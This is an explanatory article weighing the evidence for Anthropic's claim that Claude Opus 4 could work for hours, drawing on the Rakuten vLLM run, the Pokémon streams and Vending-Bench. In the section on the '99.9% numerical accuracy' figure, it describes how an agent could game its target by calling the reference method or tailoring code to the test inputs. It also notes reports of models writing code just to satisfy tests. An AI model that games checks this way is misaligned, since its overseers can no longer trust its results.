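# Could Claude Opus 4 work autonomously for hours? The evidence for Anthropic's 2025 claim

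## What Anthropic claimed, and what "working for hours" can mean

Claude Opus 4 is a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce new text, including computer code. Anthropic released it on 22 May 2025 together with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The company promoted Opus 4 mainly for programming and claimed it could work on a long task for hours. Anthropic's main example came from the Japanese internet company Rakuten, where Opus 4 worked on one piece of software for about seven hours. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, later estimated that the model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 80 to 100 minutes.

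The figures of seven hours and an hour and a half differ partly because they rest on different kinds of evidence, and partly because Anthropic, its customers and the press used "hours" to mean several different things.

### The wording of the launch post

The original claims are in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, the post that announced the two models. It opens by crediting Opus 4 with "sustained performance" on complex, long-running tasks. Further down, Anthropic described these as tasks that need "focused effort and thousands of steps", and added that the model had "the ability to work continuously for several hours". A list of customers' verdicts follows, and there Anthropic reported that Rakuten had tested the model on a demanding open-source refactor "running independently for 7 hours with sustained performance". (To refactor a program is to reorganise its code without changing what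 the program does. Open-source code is code that anyone may read and reuse.)

The general claim is vague. "Ability" doesn't specify how often the model can work that long, and "several hours" could mean three or eight. Anthropic also described Opus 4 as "dramatically outperforming all Sonnet models" in this respect, but gave no figures for either.

Anthropic was much more exact about its benchmark results in the same post. It gave a score of 72.5% on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. An appendix explains that this score comes from 500 problems and a model with two tools, and that a set-up that makes several attempts at each problem and picks the best scored 79.4%. For the claim about hours, Anthropic did not list the tasks, count the runs or report how many of them went wrong. That is normal for a product announcement, but it leaves the Rakuten run as the only concrete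 support in the post for a claim about what the model can do in general.

In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new frontier models* (2025), Yusuke Kaji, Rakuten's general manager of AI, said the run lasted "nearly seven hours", which Anthropic had rounded up. Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, told the same outlet that with earlier models "you could eke out maybe 30 minutes to an hour of coherent performance". He said Anthropic had seen even longer runs in its own testing, and that the model runs for seven hours on tasks like Rakuten's. The launch post omits that condition, and news coverage rarely mentioned it.

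### How the press carried it

Some reporters stayed close to the source. *Startup Anthropic says its new AI model can code for hours* (Dastin, 2025), from Reuters, reported that a customer "had Opus 4 coding for nearly seven hours" and that an Anthropic researcher had set up a 24-hour session of a Pokémon game. *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* (Goldman and Nolan, 2025) introduced the Rakuten run as an example "provided by the company". *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (Axios, 2025) was also careful, reporting that the company says its model can perform thousands of steps over hours of work "without losing focus", though that last phrase is an addition.

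Other reports compared the run to a working day. Eadicicco's *Anthropic says its new AI model can work almost an entire workday*, for CNN, reported that the model could handle larger projects for about a full workday "without additional prompts from a human", but added that this was not a one-to-one match for a human day, in which people switch between tasks. ITPro's *Anthropic’s new AI model could be a game changer for developers* suggested, based on the run at Rakuten, that developers could use Opus 4 for their whole working day.

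VentureBeat (2025) made the strongest claims. In one sentence, its article goes from the same single run of nearly seven hours to calling Opus 4 a collaborator capable of "day-long projects". A paragraph later, it says AI systems in general can take complex software projects "from conception to completion". Neither Anthropic nor Rakuten had claimed that. A run that lasts most of a day is not the same as a project that would take a person a day, and neither has to end in a finished product.

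The meaning of the seven-hour figure shifted again in September, when Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reuters' *Anthropic launches Claude 4.5, touts better abilities, targets business customers* (2025) still described a seven-hour run for one client. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), however, reported that Opus 4 "could operate autonomously for only seven hours". This presented one customer's best-known run as the model's limit, although Albert had spoken of longer runs on the day Opus 4 launched.

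### How a language model comes to work for hours at all

A language model by itself answers a request once and stops. To get hours of work out of it, developers run it as an agent, in a loop. The model receives a goal, such as "make this program run faster", and writes a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running tests. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses the result to choose its next action, and the loop continues until the model marks the job as done, the software reaches a limit or a person stops it. One turn of this loop is roughly what Anthropic means by a "step" in "thousands of steps".

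The scaffold (or harness) is the software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages what the model can see. It can be very small: the one Anthropic used for its SWE-bench score has just two tools, a command line and a file editor. At Rakuten the scaffold was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, according to an Anthropic customer story. So "Opus 4 worked for seven hours" means Opus 4 running in Claude Code, and the same model might have run for a shorter or longer time in a different scaffold.

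Managing which text the model has available is the harder part of the scaffold's job. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Opus 4's window holds 200,000 tokens, about the length of a fair-sized book. A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat less than an English word. An agent fills the window quickly because the goal, the files it has opened, its test results and its reasoning all take up room. If each step adds 500 tokens, which is a few dozen lines of code, the window is full after 400 steps. A run of 2,000 steps would produce a million tokens, enough to fill five windows.

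Thousands of steps do not fit in the context window, so the scaffold has to drop or condense older text during the run. The agent may then lose the reason for a decision or the knowledge that an approach has already failed. The remedy Anthropic stressed at the launch is the memory file, a note that the agent writes to disk and rereads after earlier text has left its context window. Albert compared these notes to "sticky notes" that the model can refer back to when its memory "has to be wiped again". Dianne Penn, of Anthropic's technical staff, told Goldman and Nolan that the model tracks its progress in a sort of file system, which it checks before taking further steps. While playing Pokémon, Opus 4 kept a file titled "Navigation Guide".

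Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 writes memory files when developers build an application that gives it access to local files. Without that access, it can't write them.

These mechanisms are meant to protect what could be called sustained coherence, meaning that late in a long run the agent still keeps to the goal, remembers what it found earlier and makes progress. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, seems to have had this in mind when he told Dastin that models need to "work autonomously and work coherently" for longer periods to have the economic effect he expects. "Sustained performance" in the launch post is probably a looser name for the same thing. Coherence has no unit of its own, so people report hours instead.

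### Four things that "hours" can refer to

Run time, the simplest quantity, is the clock time from the start of an agent's run to its end, whatever the run achieves. Anyone with a log can read it off, but it depends on many things besides the agent's ability. If an agent spends forty minutes of every hour waiting for slow tests, those minutes still count. And if engineers doubled the speed of the model and its tools, the same work would take half as long, which would be better for customers but make the run time sound less impressive.

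Unattended time is the clock time an agent works between one human input and the next. This is closer to what a buyer cares about, since a person can do something else during it. Measuring it requires a record of every human message during the run. "Autonomously" and "independently" suggest that there were no such messages, though people also use the words for runs in which someone occasionally answered a question or approved a command.

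The human time of a task is how long a skilled person would need to do it, which is separate from both of these. It measures the size of the work and has no fixed relation to how long the agent takes. An agent may need only ten minutes for routine edits that would take a person an afternoon, yet spend hours on something a person would settle quickly. METR's estimate for Opus 4 is in human time.

The remaining quantity is whether the result was correct, which is not measured in time. An agent can run all day and produce a program that does not work, or one that passes the tests it was given but fails on cases nobody tested.

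An invented example shows how far these can differ. A company asks an agent to move a small billing program from one database to another, a job that would take one of its engineers an hour. The agent starts at nine in the morning. At ten the engineer notices that it is editing the wrong folder and tells it so. At half past ten she gives it a password it needs. At half past one she tells it to stop rewriting a test it cannot pass. At three the agent reports that it has finished, and the next day the company finds that the new program drops every invoice with a discount on it.

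The agent ran for six hours, and its longest unattended stretch was three hours, from half past ten to half past one. The task would take a person one hour, and the agent's result was wrong. The company's marketing department could truthfully write that the agent had coded for six hours, or that it had worked for "up to three hours without help". An evaluator who measures agents as METR does would record a failure on a one-hour task.

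Run time still has some value as evidence. Earlier agents tended to lose track of the task, repeat themselves or stop. If Albert was right that they stayed coherent for an hour at most, a run of nearly seven hours suggests that something improved, but that depends on what the agent did in the later hours. The length of the run is good evidence of sustained coherence if the agent was still solving new parts of the problem in the sixth hour. If it was repeating itself by then, the extra hours are either no evidence of coherence or evidence against it.

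Anthropic's wording is mostly about run time. "Work continuously for several hours" gives a duration, and "running independently" adds that the time was unattended. "Sustained performance" suggests something about the quality of the work but doesn't measure it. The post doesn't give an estimate of how long the Rakuten job would have taken a person. VentureBeat's article replaced the two things Rakuten had reported, run time and unattended operation, with two it had not. "Day-long projects" is a claim about human time, and "from conception to completion" is a claim about the result.

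Anthropic has since separated some of these meanings. In its economic research on how people use Claude Code, it cites METR's evaluations as evidence that models can complete tasks that would take a person hours, and it treats how much people steer the agent in practice as a separate question.

### Price, size and whether anyone can still run it

Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4 and $75 per million output tokens. The programmer Willison noted in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table* that its predecessor, Opus 3, had the same price. Long runs may cost more than these prices suggest, because the scaffold normally sends the accumulated text back to the model at every step. With 100,000 tokens in the context window, input alone costs $1.50 a step at full price, or $1,500 for a thousand steps. Developers can cut this considerably by caching the repeated text, and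 Anthropic introduced caching for up to an hour the day it released Opus 4. A test that repeats a seven-hour run a few dozen times would still be expensive.

Google Cloud's *Claude Opus 4* lists limits of 200,000 tokens of input and 32,000 of output. Willison had hoped for an input limit of a million, to match the rival models GPT-4.1 and Gemini Pro. Memory files therefore matter more for Opus 4 than for a model with a larger input limit.

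An outsider who wants to check the claims today will have trouble getting access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced Opus 4's retirement on 14 April 2026 and retired it on 15 June 2026, and requests to a retired model fail. Cloud companies that resell the model set their own dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gave 31 May 2026 as the end date for Opus 4 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and the later *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* no longer lists it among the models awaiting their end date. Google Cloud had promised only that it would not retire the model before 14 May 2026, and it is unclear whether it still offers Opus 4. The closest substitute on Bedrock is the successor, Opus 4.1, which existing customers can use until 8 January 2027, but a run with that model would be evidence about Opus 4.1, not Opus 4.

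Anthropic kept the older Opus 3 available to paying subscribers of its chat service after retiring it, but its deprecation page mentions no such arrangement for Opus 4. Anthropic acknowledges there that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, and hopes to make past models public again, but has given no date.

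## The customer report: Rakuten's seven-hour run

Opus 4 has been retired, so outsiders can't easily repeat the Rakuten run, and the evidence for it is limited to a few short accounts from Rakuten and Anthropic. Anthropic's launch post has one sentence about the run, Yusuke Kaji of Rakuten supplied another, and a case study Anthropic published later has a paragraph on it. The accounts differ on what the agent was doing and how much help it had.

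### Comparing the accounts

On launch day Anthropic called the job a refactor and wrote that it ran "independently". SiliconANGLE quoted Kaji the same day describing a "complex open-source project", and he didn't mention refactoring. Anthropic's product page *The best AI for developers* has his statement almost word for word, so reporters were probably working from a prepared quotation. VentureBeat combined the two versions into a refactoring project that took place "during testing at Rakuten". The run must have happened before the release, since Kaji was describing it that day.

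The details come from Anthropic's case study, *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code*. The engineer was Kenta Naruse, who works on machine learning at Rakuten. He asked Claude Code to add a method for extracting activation vectors to vLLM, a large open-source program, and it finished in seven hours "in a single run". Naruse said he wrote no code in that time and "just provided occasional guidance". Rakuten also published the case study on its news site, but the passage about the run is identical, so it isn't independent confirmation.

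| Account | Model or tool | Job | Length | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, launch post | Opus 4 | Open-source refactor | 7 hours | "Independently" |
| Kaji, in SiliconANGLE | Opus 4 | Complex open-source project | Nearly 7 hours | "Autonomously" |
| Anthropic, case study | Claude Code | New extraction method in vLLM | 7 hours | "Occasional guidance" |

Anthropic never mentions Opus 4 in the case study, but it is fairly safe to infer that Naruse's session is the one from the launch post. The company, the length and the open-source setting all match, and Naruse recalled that colleagues came to ask him about the session "after the announcement". Anthropic also wrote on its product page from the same period that Claude Code "embeds Claude Opus 4". Rakuten had been using Claude Code since March 2025, so an older model could in principle have done the work. But then Rakuten would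 have had two seven-hour runs within a few months, and Anthropic would have advertised only one at the launch.

The word "refactor" is harder to explain, since a method for extracting activation vectors is a new feature for vLLM. Anthropic calls the work a "refactoring project" in the case study's summary but describes the new method in the text. Perhaps Naruse's agent had to reorganise parts of vLLM to add the method. The label is still misleading, because refactoring a huge program suggests changes throughout, and a new method may touch only a few files.

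Later retellings made larger claims. In March 2026, *7 hours. No human. 99.9% accurate*, in the newsletter Claude Code for Non-Coders, Marketers & Business Owners, described "hundreds of files to modernize" and a project estimated at three months that Rakuten finished in weeks. Neither Rakuten nor Anthropic has mentioned the files or the estimate in connection with this run, and "no human" contradicts Naruse's account.

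### vLLM and activation vectors

vLLM is an inference engine, a program that runs an already trained language model and returns its answers, usually to many users at once. Companies use it to get as much work as possible out of expensive graphics processors. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, calls it the most widely used open-source program of its kind.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, called the token's activation vector. The software running the model normally discards these vectors once it no longer needs them. Extracting them means saving copies from chosen layers for study or other use.

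Researchers use activation vectors to see what a model is responding to, and sometimes to change its behaviour. A team from IBM Research planned to demonstrate both at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The planned uses included detecting instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text a model reads, and "steering" a model's writing by altering its activations while it runs. Anthropic doesn't explain what Rakuten wanted the vectors for, but Rakuten builds its own language models, which could explain its interest.

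In a simple program, a few lines of code can extract the activations by copying them as the model computes them. The optimisations that make engines like vLLM fast also make extraction harder. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found that with SGLang, a rival engine, it could not simply "hook the model and save the tensors" (arrays of numbers). vLLM processes text from many requests together, so the extraction code has to work out which activations belong to which request. When two requests begin with the same text, vLLM also reuses earlier results and doesn't recompute the activations for the shared part, so there is nothing to copy.

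Such tools are useful because they are fast. Goodfire estimated that collecting activations for three billion tokens at 100 tokens a second would take about a year. Demand for these tools continued after Naruse's session. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) still described inference engines as having limited support for extracting a model's internal numbers, and presented an add-on to provide it.

The task was real engineering that required the agent to understand how vLLM moves data around. It was also narrow, because Naruse asked for one method with a well-defined output, much less than the complete software projects that some press reports described.

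### What "99.9% numerical accuracy" measures

According to Anthropic, the new code reached 99.9% numerical accuracy "compared to the reference method". A reference method is an existing way of getting the same numbers, usually slower and simpler. An engineer compares the results of both on the same text. Neither company has named the reference method or explained how it calculated the percentage, and different calculations could give different figures.

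For an activation vector of 4,096 numbers, 99.9% could mean that the numbers are off by 0.1% on average, which would put the new code very close to the reference. But engineers often compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If 99.9% means a similarity of 0.999, two vectors of equal length would differ by about 4.5% of that length (the square root of 2 × 0.001). The figure could also mean that 99.9% of the numbers match, in which case about four of the 4,096 could be wrong by any amount.

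Nobody should expect a perfect match, because computers round their results, and different chips and programs round at different points. Luu mentions code changes that "nudge a model's outputs just enough on one backend [type of hardware] to matter". *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) is devoted to making results reproducible, with vLLM as the test program. The missing 0.1% at Rakuten may come from ordinary rounding or from a small bug, and we can't tell which from the published figure.

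The figure also covers only the cases that somebody compared, and neither company has listed the models, layers or texts. That matters because, Luu warns, new vLLM code can pass all the project's automatic tests and still slow a model down or lead to wrong answers. The project released a new version in May 2026 and needed two emergency fixes within days. One model had stopped working on a particular type of chip when users split it across several chips, and another had become much slower on different hardware. A method that matches its reference on one processor could similarly fail when the model is split across eight.

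In the text of the case study, the 99.9% figure concerns the numbers that one new method produced. The summary at the top gives it as "99.9% accuracy on complex code modifications", which a reader could easily take to mean that Claude Code gets 999 out of 1,000 code changes right.

For an agent, though, a numerical target like this is very useful. It can write some code, run both methods on a sample sentence and compare the results without human help. If the vectors agree up to the eleventh layer and differ at the twelfth, the agent can tell roughly where the mistake is. The check works as well in the sixth hour as in the first, even if the agent has lost the early part of the session from its context window. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Claude Code had the reference during the run or Naruse made the comparison afterwards, but he would have had little reason to withhold it.

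An agent can also reach a target like this by cheating. It could call the reference method from inside the new code, or adjust the code until it gives the right numbers only for the test sentences. Alex Albert of Anthropic told SiliconANGLE about similar behaviour, such as models writing extra code just to satisfy the tests. Anthropic reported that both Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them. That makes cheating less of a concern, but someone would have to read Naruse's code to rule it out.

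### The 12.5 million lines

Anthropic's case study describes vLLM as a library with 12.5 million lines of code in multiple programming languages. It is right about the languages. Factory's *vLLM*, an automatically generated guide to the code, describes a Python package and a large body of code in C++ and CUDA, a language for graphics processors.

The count of 12.5 million lines is probably several times too high. In July 2025 Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / vllm-project / vllm*, a catalogue entry for the project, gave the repository's size as 64.9 megabytes. A typical line of Python has 30 or 40 characters, and at 35 characters a line, 64.9 megabytes would hold fewer than two million lines.

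This check is rough because the listed size may refer to compressed files. At 35 characters a line, 12.5 million lines come to about 440 megabytes, which would have to be compressed almost sevenfold to fit the listed size, with no room left for the project's past versions. The file counts in Factory's guide also suggest that the figure is too high. The guide lists about 1,170 test files and 290 model implementations, which would total about 1.5 million lines even at a generous 1,000 lines each. The figure may include other software that vLLM depends on, or it may be a count of characters instead of lines. Neither company has explained it.

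The size of the codebase has little effect on how hard the task was. Even one million lines, at ten tokens a line, would fill Opus 4's context window 50 times over, so the agent can't have read the whole program and must have searched for the parts it needed. A person new to vLLM would do the same. If the reported size is a mistake, it is mainly a reason to treat the case study's other round figures with some care.

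### What the companies have not published

The biggest gap is that neither company has disclosed how often Naruse guided the agent, when he did so, or what he told it. If he sent three messages, they split the seven hours into four stretches, the longest of which lasted at least an hour and three quarters. If he sent six, evenly spaced, the agent never worked alone for more than an hour, which is the upper end of what Albert said earlier models could manage. Either case could fairly be described as "occasional guidance."

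The content of the messages matters as much. "Carry on" tells the agent nothing new, but "you're reading the numbers from the wrong layer" might save a run that would otherwise have failed. Naruse later described the session as needing "minimal human input", so the guidance was probably light, but it could still have included a decisive correction of that kind.

Rakuten also didn't report any failed attempts. "In a single run" suggests that Naruse didn't have to restart the agent, but he may have tried the task before or given Claude Code other long tasks that went badly. Nor did Rakuten report how an older model did on the same job. In the case study, Anthropic writes that Rakuten had evaluated existing coding tools and found that most "required constant human guidance", but it doesn't name the tools or give results.

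Nobody has published an estimate of how long the vLLM task would have taken a person, so it can't be placed on METR's scale. Anthropic's case study gives other human times that readers could mistake for such an estimate. Rakuten's teams cut the average time to release a new feature from 24 working days to five, but that is an average across many projects. The case study also mentions a job that would take "over a month" by hand, but that is a later project of Naruse's, in which he planned to split an update of Rakuten's own code among 24 parallel sessions.

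It's also unclear how the agent spent the seven hours. Testing vLLM is slow. Luu counts compiling the parts that run on graphics processors and downloading models among the slowest steps, and the project's automatic tests take one to two hours on average to return a result. Naruse's agent wouldn't have needed the full set, but it would have had to load and run a model for each comparison with the reference. It may have spent some of the seven hours, perhaps a lot of them, waiting.

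Reading the code would answer several of these questions, but no copy seems to be public. Nor does any transcript of the session, talk by Naruse about it, or pull request (a proposal to add changes to a shared program) seem to be available in English or Japanese. The code could still be on GitHub without Rakuten's name on it. Some 700 people had contributed to vLLM by July 2025, so one more contribution would be easy to miss. Or Rakuten may have kept the code for internal use, which vLLM's licence allows. Kaji gave a talk on Rakuten's use of agents at an event in Tokyo in 2026, but the abstract Anthropic published doesn't mention the run.

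Until someone releases the code, outsiders can't judge whether vLLM's maintainers would have accepted it or whether it slowed the engine down. It is also unknown whether Rakuten uses the code.

### The other customers

Anthropic quoted ten companies in the launch post, five on Opus 4 and five on Sonnet 4, and only Rakuten said how long the model had worked. The others on Opus 4 mostly praised the quality of its work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, called it a leap forward in understanding complex code, and Replit reported more precise changes across multiple files. Block said it improved code quality during editing and debugging, and Cognition said it handled critical steps that earlier models had missed.

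Two of the statements about Sonnet 4 are more relevant to long autonomous work, though neither gave a duration. Sourcegraph, which makes tools for searching code, said the model stays "on track longer", and iGent said it was good at building apps with several features autonomously. iGent also said that errors in navigating a codebase fell from 20% to almost zero.

On its product page, Anthropic published fuller statements from ten customers, including two new ones, Vercel and Tessl. Kaji's is again the only one that gives a duration. At the top of the page, Anthropic says Claude Code completes development tasks lasting "hours" in one pass, but it gives no source or number.

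The other eleven companies did not mention long runs, so there is no second case to support Rakuten's. That does not mean they tried long runs and failed. Anthropic may have asked each company about a different strength of the model, and several sell products in which a person works alongside the AI, where a seven-hour run would be unusual.

### What one published success can establish

The run very likely happened. Kaji and Naruse described it publicly under their own names, and a publicist wouldn't invent Naruse's admission that he gave some guidance. Their accounts are good evidence that, by May 2025, an agent almost certainly running Opus 4 had once worked for about seven hours on a difficult programming task, with some help, and ended with code that produced nearly the right numbers.

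A single case chosen for publication is very weak evidence of how often such runs succeed. Suppose engineers at companies with early access gave Opus 4 twenty long jobs, and it had only a 10% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of at least one success would still be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it succeeded half the time, the chance would be almost 100%. Anthropic would probably have had a success to publish in either case, so the story barely helps to distinguish a model that usually fails from one that works half the time.

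The evidence would be stronger if this had been Naruse's only attempt and he had promised to report the result whatever it was. Even then, one success in one try would make only success rates below about 5% look implausible, because a model with a lower rate would be very unlikely to succeed the first time.

Nothing suggests such a promise. Anthropic wanted a striking example for its launch, and Rakuten benefited from providing one because it was promoting its own adoption of AI. Kaji also appears in an OpenAI case study of its rival coding agent, Codex, so he doesn't favour a single supplier. But both case studies are advertising, which usually leaves out failed runs.

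In *Working at the frontier*, a 2026 article about Rakuten's use of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that before this model, leaving an agent alone on a task of several hours "was always a gamble". Kaji explained that everything went well if the agent chose the right path at the start, but otherwise it spent a long time correcting itself or never reached the goal. His team therefore had to break work into "well-defined chunks" before handing it over.

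Kaji didn't name Opus 4 or give a failure rate, and Anthropic now had a reason to make its older models look worse, just as it had a reason to make Opus 4 look good in 2025. Still, his description fits what is known of the vLLM session, in which Naruse had a well-defined task and was there to give guidance.

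## Long runs that outsiders could observe

In early 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude playing Pokémon Red on Twitch, a live video site. Anyone could watch these runs, unlike Naruse's session, which nobody outside Rakuten saw. Anthropic returned to the game when it promoted Opus 4. Viewers recorded how far each model got and where it got stuck.

### How Claude played Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a Game Boy game from the 1990s. The player explores a large map, trains a team of creatures and has to beat eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge. After the eighth badge, the player goes through a cave called Victory Road and fights a last series of battles. The obstacles come in a roughly fixed order, so the number of badges is a fair measure of how far a player has got. The game also mostly waits for the player's input, which suits a model that needs several seconds to choose a move.

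Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, developed the Pokémon project to see how Claude copes with work over a very long period. The scaffold is a loop much like the one in Claude Code. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze quoted the instructions for a basic version that Hershey made public. The software captures a screenshot from an emulator (a program that imitates the Game Boy), reads the state of the game from the emulator's memory and sends both to Claude. In the early stream, Claude replied with a paragraph of reasoning and a button press or two, which the emulator carried out before the loop repeated. Claude received nothing between screenshots, so it never saw its character walking or bumping into a tree.

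The text from the game's memory helped Claude considerably. Language models read pixel art badly, so Hershey supplied this text and an overlay on the picture to limit the effect of misread screens. Claude also knew the gym leaders' names and order from its training text, though Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically to play.

A game like this soon outgrows the context window, so the agent has to keep notes. The "Navigation Guide" that Anthropic pictured in the launch post was one of these memory files, and the caption described it as "real notes taken by Opus 4 while playing Pokémon". Two of its entries appear in *Anthropic debuts new Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus models*: "If stuck, try OPPOSITE approach" and "Change Y-coordinate when horizontal movement fails". (The Y-coordinate is the character's position up or down the map.)

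These are general rules for getting unstuck, which suggests that the agent learned from failed moves and saved the lesson. A picture of the notes can't show whether the agent reread them at the right moment or whether following them helped. Trying the opposite direction, for example, is bad advice if the exit is a little further along the same way.

Anthropic's launch post praised Opus 4 for creating memory files, but on the public stream Hershey gave it a single file that already existed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played before it, could make as many files as it liked, and viewers thought this usually hurt it. In one case, 3.7 Sonnet escaped from a cave called Mt. Moon by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, wrongly concluded that it had found the way through, and deleted all its notes on the cave. Hershey considered the single file much better. Some of the improvement in memory between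 the two models may therefore have come from the scaffold.

### Twenty-four hours against 45 minutes

Anthropic told Wired that Opus 4 had played Pokémon for 24 hours, compared with 45 minutes for the earlier model. This is probably not a 32-fold increase in run time, because the earlier model was likely Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the same article reported had spent "dozens of hours" stuck in one city. Engadget also reported that 3.7 Sonnet was still playing after more than a month on Twitch, over several attempts.

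The 45 minutes must measure something narrower, probably how long the model kept to a plan before losing track of it. That would fit Alex Albert's statement to SiliconANGLE that earlier models managed 30 minutes to an hour of coherent performance. The 24 hours might then be the same kind of judgement about Opus 4. That judgement depends heavily on the judge's standard, such as how many pointless loops they allow before they stop counting.

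Dastin's report for Reuters described the 24 hours as the length of a session that an Anthropic researcher had set up. The figure may therefore be only how long somebody left Opus 4 running, in which case Anthropic compared its run time with the time another model stayed coherent.

Measured by badges, Opus 4's progress was much less dramatic. Hershey told a Wired reporter at the launch that the model had earned three, which was no further than 3.7 Sonnet had got. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, by michaelyliu6, had already recorded the older model's third badge. Earning that badge is a real achievement, since the third gym requires the player to use Cut (a move that clears certain trees) and solve a puzzle with hidden buttons (*Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Still, Anthropic left the badge count out of the launch post and wrote about the notes instead.

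The next models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, also got stuck in the same part of the game, around the hideout of a criminal gang called Team Rocket and the gym of the fourth leader, Erika. They reached it faster, though.

### Continuing, remembering and progressing

To stay coherent over a long run, an agent must remember what it found earlier and make progress towards its goal. It can keep running without doing either, because the software prompts it for its next move for as long as someone pays for the run.

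There is good evidence that Opus 4 could keep working through long runs, and fairly good evidence that it could remember what it had done. Hershey told viewers that it was much better than its predecessors at keeping track, and that it even noticed that it had spent 100 steps on a single obstacle. However, its progress only matched the older model's. An agent that remembers its failed attempts may still have no better idea of what to try next.

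The badge count can understate coherence, though, because other weaknesses also hold a player back. Claude models of that period were poor at recognising doors, trees and characters on the screen. If an agent remembers that it needs to cut down a tree but can't see which one, better memory won't get it into the gym. So the three badges don't disprove Anthropic's claim about memory, but they do show that a model could play "for 24 hours" without getting any further than one that supposedly managed 45 minutes.

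Progress can also happen with very little memory. Opus 4.5 spent weeks searching an office tower called Silph Co. for a key card that was lying on the floor. It repeatedly walked past the card or dismissed it as unimportant, then one day picked it up for no apparent reason. A log of only the hours and the result would make this look like a long, patient and successful search.

### From three badges to a finished game

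Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was the first Claude model to get past Erika's gym. It first walked around the building for about four days, some 8,000 steps of the loop, trying to pass through walls and at one point to cut through the roof. Then it left, finished the hideout and other tasks, and found the right tree almost at once when it returned more than 13,000 steps later. Anthropic had claimed at launch that Opus 4 could handle tasks of "thousands of steps", and Opus 4.5's run was also thousands of steps long.

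After about 230,000 steps Opus 4.5 had all eight badges and was stuck in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow Up* credits much of this progress to persistence and suggests that a human with the same weaknesses would have given up long before. One mansion had taken 112,000 steps, almost half of the run.

Opus 4.5's notes had also improved. Viewers found that it could usually return to a place once it had written down how to get there. Early on it missed an item it would need in Victory Road, and many thousands of steps later it went back and found it quickly. But a wrong note could delay it for days. Opus 4.6, the next model, once recorded what a boulder switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its memory.

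Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, far fewer than its predecessor needed, and then stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, a year after Opus 4 launched with three badges. Viewers attributed the success largely to better vision, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches.

Hershey kept changing the scaffold, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the models. Levine, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, quoted part of the project's list of changes for Opus 4.5. The scaffold now steered the character around floor tiles that spin it in an unwanted direction, and waited for the character to stop moving before taking the next screenshot. Those tiles are the main difficulty in Team Rocket's hideout, where the earlier models had failed.

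For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for saving screenshots as a visual memory. He also let the model press more buttons in each step, so its step count can't be compared directly with older ones. Other changes made the scaffold weaker. For example, Hershey removed a second copy of Claude that had criticised the player's moves. Luck also played a part, because Opus 4.7 threw away an item that teaches a move for escaping from caves. Earlier models had used that move to abandon half-solved puzzles.

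Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a scaffold can matter. It finished Pokémon Blue, a near-identical game, in May 2025, the month Anthropic released Opus 4, after 813 hours and about 106,500 steps. Its scaffold included a map that filled in as the model explored, and separate helpers for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. Nobody seems to have run both models through the whole game in the same scaffold, partly because each developer had free access to only one company's models. Such a test is much harder to run now that Opus 4 has been retired.

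By June 2026 much of that help was no longer necessary. In *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported that its newer model Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots alone, with no maps, navigation aids or text from the game's memory. qingze has since reported repeating the run.

Researchers have begun to measure speed as well as completion. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts the frames of game time that a model needs to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021, which is about 45 minutes of play, and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140. The human record is about 40,435, or roughly 11 minutes. Three models won the badge, and a test of completion alone would score them the same.

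### A simulated vending business

Playing Pokémon tests a model's vision as well as its coherence. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tried to isolate coherence by giving an agent a long job made of easy parts. Their company, Andon Labs, built a simulation in which the agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices, and send a second agent to restock the machine and collect the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula based on prices, weather and the day of the week determines what customers buy.

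A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, less than a sixth of Opus 4's context window, but it can save notes and search them. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time, about as long as the one at Rakuten. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash, including what is still in the machine, plus the wholesale value of unsold goods.

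Backlund and Petersson published their paper three months before Opus 4 came out, so the most closely related model they tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their results are still useful for judging claims about long runs, because the two ran each model five times and reported the worst run as well as the average.

| Player | Runs | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
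| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 | 80% |
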